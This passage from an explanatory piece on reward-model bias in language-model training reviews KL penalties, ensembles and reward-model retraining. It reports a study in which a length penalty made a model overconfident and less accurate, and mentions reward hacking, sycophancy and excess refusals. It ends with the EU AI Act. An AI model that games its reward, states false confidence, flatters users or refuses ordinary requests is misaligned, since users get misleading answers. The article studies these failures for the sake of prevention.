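A *KL penalty* penalises a move towards accuracy as much as a move towards flattery, and it can fail if the reward model's errors are sometimes enormous. A good test score for the reward model does not make the penalty safe either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error and then trained language models against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's test accuracy and the results of training was 0.61, and a moderate KL penalty raised it only to 0.67.

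*Early stopping* has the drawbacks described earlier. The developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward to know when to stop, and a cautious stopping rule gives up some of the possible improvement.

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. Like averaging the hiring company's records, this only helps with errors that the models don't share. Lamparth and colleagues measured how length affected the scores that five reward models gave to answers to the same question. Four of the five tended to score longer answers higher, so averaging all five scores would not remove the tendency. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2024 study Lamparth and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

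*Retraining* addresses a different weakness. A reward model learns from answers written before training, and its scores become less reliable as the language model's writing changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining the whole reward model at every step would take too much computation. They tested updating only its final layer, as well as their own method, which also feeds the reward model the language model's internal signals. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's output to a comparison text.

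| Reward model during training | Conversation, adjusted for length | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Final layer retrained | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Retraining the final layer helped a little in conversation but made summaries considerably worse. One reason may be that the labels came from the reward model's own scores. At each step, the program took several answers to the same question and labelled the highest-scoring one "better" and the lowest-scoring one "worse". If the reward model overrates long answers, it will tend to label them "better" and reinforce the error when it is retrained on those labels. Predictive policing has a similar feedback loop. Because the labels come from the model itself, only new human judgements would add outside information.

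Huang and colleagues' own method uses the same kind of labels, but some evidence suggests that it did more than reinforce old errors. The reward model's accuracy on separate preference comparisons rose from 72% to 77–79%, and in the conversation test shown here, the language model's answers were 9% shorter than with a fixed reward model. But they did not report whether other problems, such as overconfidence, became more common.

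### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

That omission matters because reward models usually overrate several things at once. If a developer removes the reward for one of them, training may simply push harder on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*. They define it by comparing two language models, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. A correction can have five outcomes:

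- *Success*: the answers get better, and no other irrelevant feature changes.
- *Contaminated success*: the answers get better, but another irrelevant feature changes too.
- *Bias substitution*: another irrelevant feature changes, and the answers get worse or fail to improve.
- *Overcorrection*: the answers get worse, although no other irrelevant feature changes.
- *No effect*: neither the quality of the answers nor any other irrelevant feature changes.

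The outcome can also depend on the data the developer used to estimate the bias. A length correction based on human judgements may succeed where one based on AI judgements fails.

To test for bias substitution, the researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained the model four times at each setting. They then asked it general-knowledge questions from the standard TriviaQA set and had it state how likely each answer was to be right.

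| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence, TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But on TriviaQA, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43. Its confidence also predicted less well which answers were right, and the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without a length penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they had started, so the length penalty caused the change. All the runs included a KL penalty, which did not prevent it.

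A plausible explanation is that qualifications such as "I'm not certain, but" make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models already tend to give confident answers higher scores. The researchers did not test this explanation directly or check whether the model had started refusing more questions.

The evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence for harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15, so someone who considered the rise unimportant would call this overcorrection instead. Accuracy also varied considerably across the four runs with the strongest penalty, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%. The experiment covered one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The lighter penalty's effects were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

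The researchers also looked for a rise in sycophancy and found no significant change. A rise was plausible because a penalty on length could favour replies that side with the user. In a separate test, eight language models replied to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and replies that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. But the Llama model already gave up 65% of its correct answers when a user questioned them, so it had limited room to get worse.

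Other researchers have seen bias move in similar ways. In a 2025 experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a model trained with a length penalty ended up refusing too many requests. They also cite a 2023 study of image classifiers, in which suppressing one shortcut made the classifiers rely more on others.

### Why a fixed test set cannot show where the bias went

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. An invented example shows why this isn't enough.

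Suppose a reward model gives an answer 2 points for being accurate, 3 for being long and 3 for sounding confident. The developer then removes the points for length. In the test set, every combination of accurate or wrong, long or short, and confident or hedged is equally common. Before the correction, the model scores the accurate answer higher in 69% of comparisons between an accurate and a wrong answer. Afterwards it does so in 75%, and length no longer affects the score, so the correction appears to have worked.

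The effect of training depends on the kinds of answers the language model writes. Each of the four language models in the table initially gives two kinds of answer equally often. The developer trains them with a KL penalty under which each point of extra reward multiplies the odds of an answer by about 1.65.

| The model's two kinds of answer | Accurate, old → corrected reward | Confident, old → corrected reward | Outcome |
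|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and short; wrong and long (both hedged) | 38% → 73% | 0% → 0% | Success |
| Accurate, short and confident; wrong, long and hedged | 73% → 92% | 73% → 92% | Contaminated success |
| Accurate, long and hedged; wrong, short and confident | 73% → 38% | 27% → 62% | Bias substitution |
| Accurate and long; wrong and short (both hedged) | 92% → 73% | 0% → 0% | Overcorrection |

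In the bias substitution case, the length bonus offset the reward for false confidence, because this model's accurate answers happened to be long. Without the bonus, training makes the model less accurate than the 50% it started with, and stopping early would only reduce the loss of accuracy.

The test results are the same for all four language models because the test set doesn't contain their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and construct four language models for which the correction has these four outcomes. Any score calculated from the test set is the same for all four, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. Adding more kinds of test question does not help if the answers still don't come from the language models being compared.

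The proof relies on that mismatch. If the test set consists of the language model's own answers from before training, a developer who knows the strength of the KL penalty can predict the outcome using the formula for KL-penalised training. That prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the original model almost never gives.

Tests that only check which answer scores higher also miss changes in the spread of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling the KL penalty. Corrections often change the spread of the scores, so two reward models that rank answers identically can still produce different language models.

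### What would show that a correction worked

For the extra measurement, the developer trains the language model once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then compares the quality of the answers and every other feature that might have changed. A check that takes less compute is to use each reward model to pick the best of many answers. A second theorem shows that this comparison is enough to identify the outcome, which is true almost by definition because the researchers define the outcomes by those same changes.

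The comparison is difficult in practice because it needs a good measure of quality, and developers use reward models for lack of one. The experiment used TriviaQA accuracy, which is a poor measure of whether an answer is kind or useful. The comparison also covers only the features on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but a separate audit found that their Skywork reward model also gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between words. Because the method compares averages, it can also miss changes that cancel out, such as more confidence on hard questions and less on easy ones.

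They also recommend testing each correction at different strengths on at least two unrelated language models. If half the length penalty improves the answers but the full penalty makes them worse, the full penalty is too strong. If no strength helps, length probably carried useful information about quality.

The researchers applied some of these checks to two published corrections for length bias. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and each of five reward models chose one. The first correction estimates how scores change with length and subtracts the effect. It reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all questions together, but slightly increased it within questions, from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-question result matters more here because a reward model only chooses among answers to the same question. One reward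 model's slight tendency to favour long answers (+0.09) became a stronger tendency to favour short ones (−0.23). With another, the share of correct answers to school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other correction removes an internal signal that distinguishes long from short answers to the same question. It reduced the average correlation within questions to about 0.04. The chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models and got worse for the fifth. These results are encouraging, but some of the researchers who tested this correction had also developed it, and they did not tune the rival method for each reward model.

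They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None gave enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, counting the new tests of the two length corrections. Another 12 found that the trained models improved, but did not fully report what other features might have changed. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction affected the quality of a trained model's answers. Many of these corrections may work well, but the published evidence does not show which ones.

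### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to state what their data are supposed to measure, which could expose a poor proxy. It also requires them to look for and reduce biases that could lead to discrimination. If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires its developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

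These duties are not yet in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by those dates will be covered only if their developers significantly change the design afterwards. A company could therefore avoid the duties by leaving a biased tool as it is.

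The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act previously allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias. Now developers and users of other AI systems may do so too, if strictly necessary. An employer that wants to check its hiring tool for racial bias may no longer have to guess applicants' race from their names.

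The Digital Services Act covers social media feeds. It has applied to the first group of very large platforms since August 2023 and to other platforms since February 2024. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest ones must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce the risks that their ranking systems pose to fundamental rights and public debate. A chronological feed can satisfy the rule on profiling, but the experiment on X suggests that switching to one may not undo what an algorithm has already changed.
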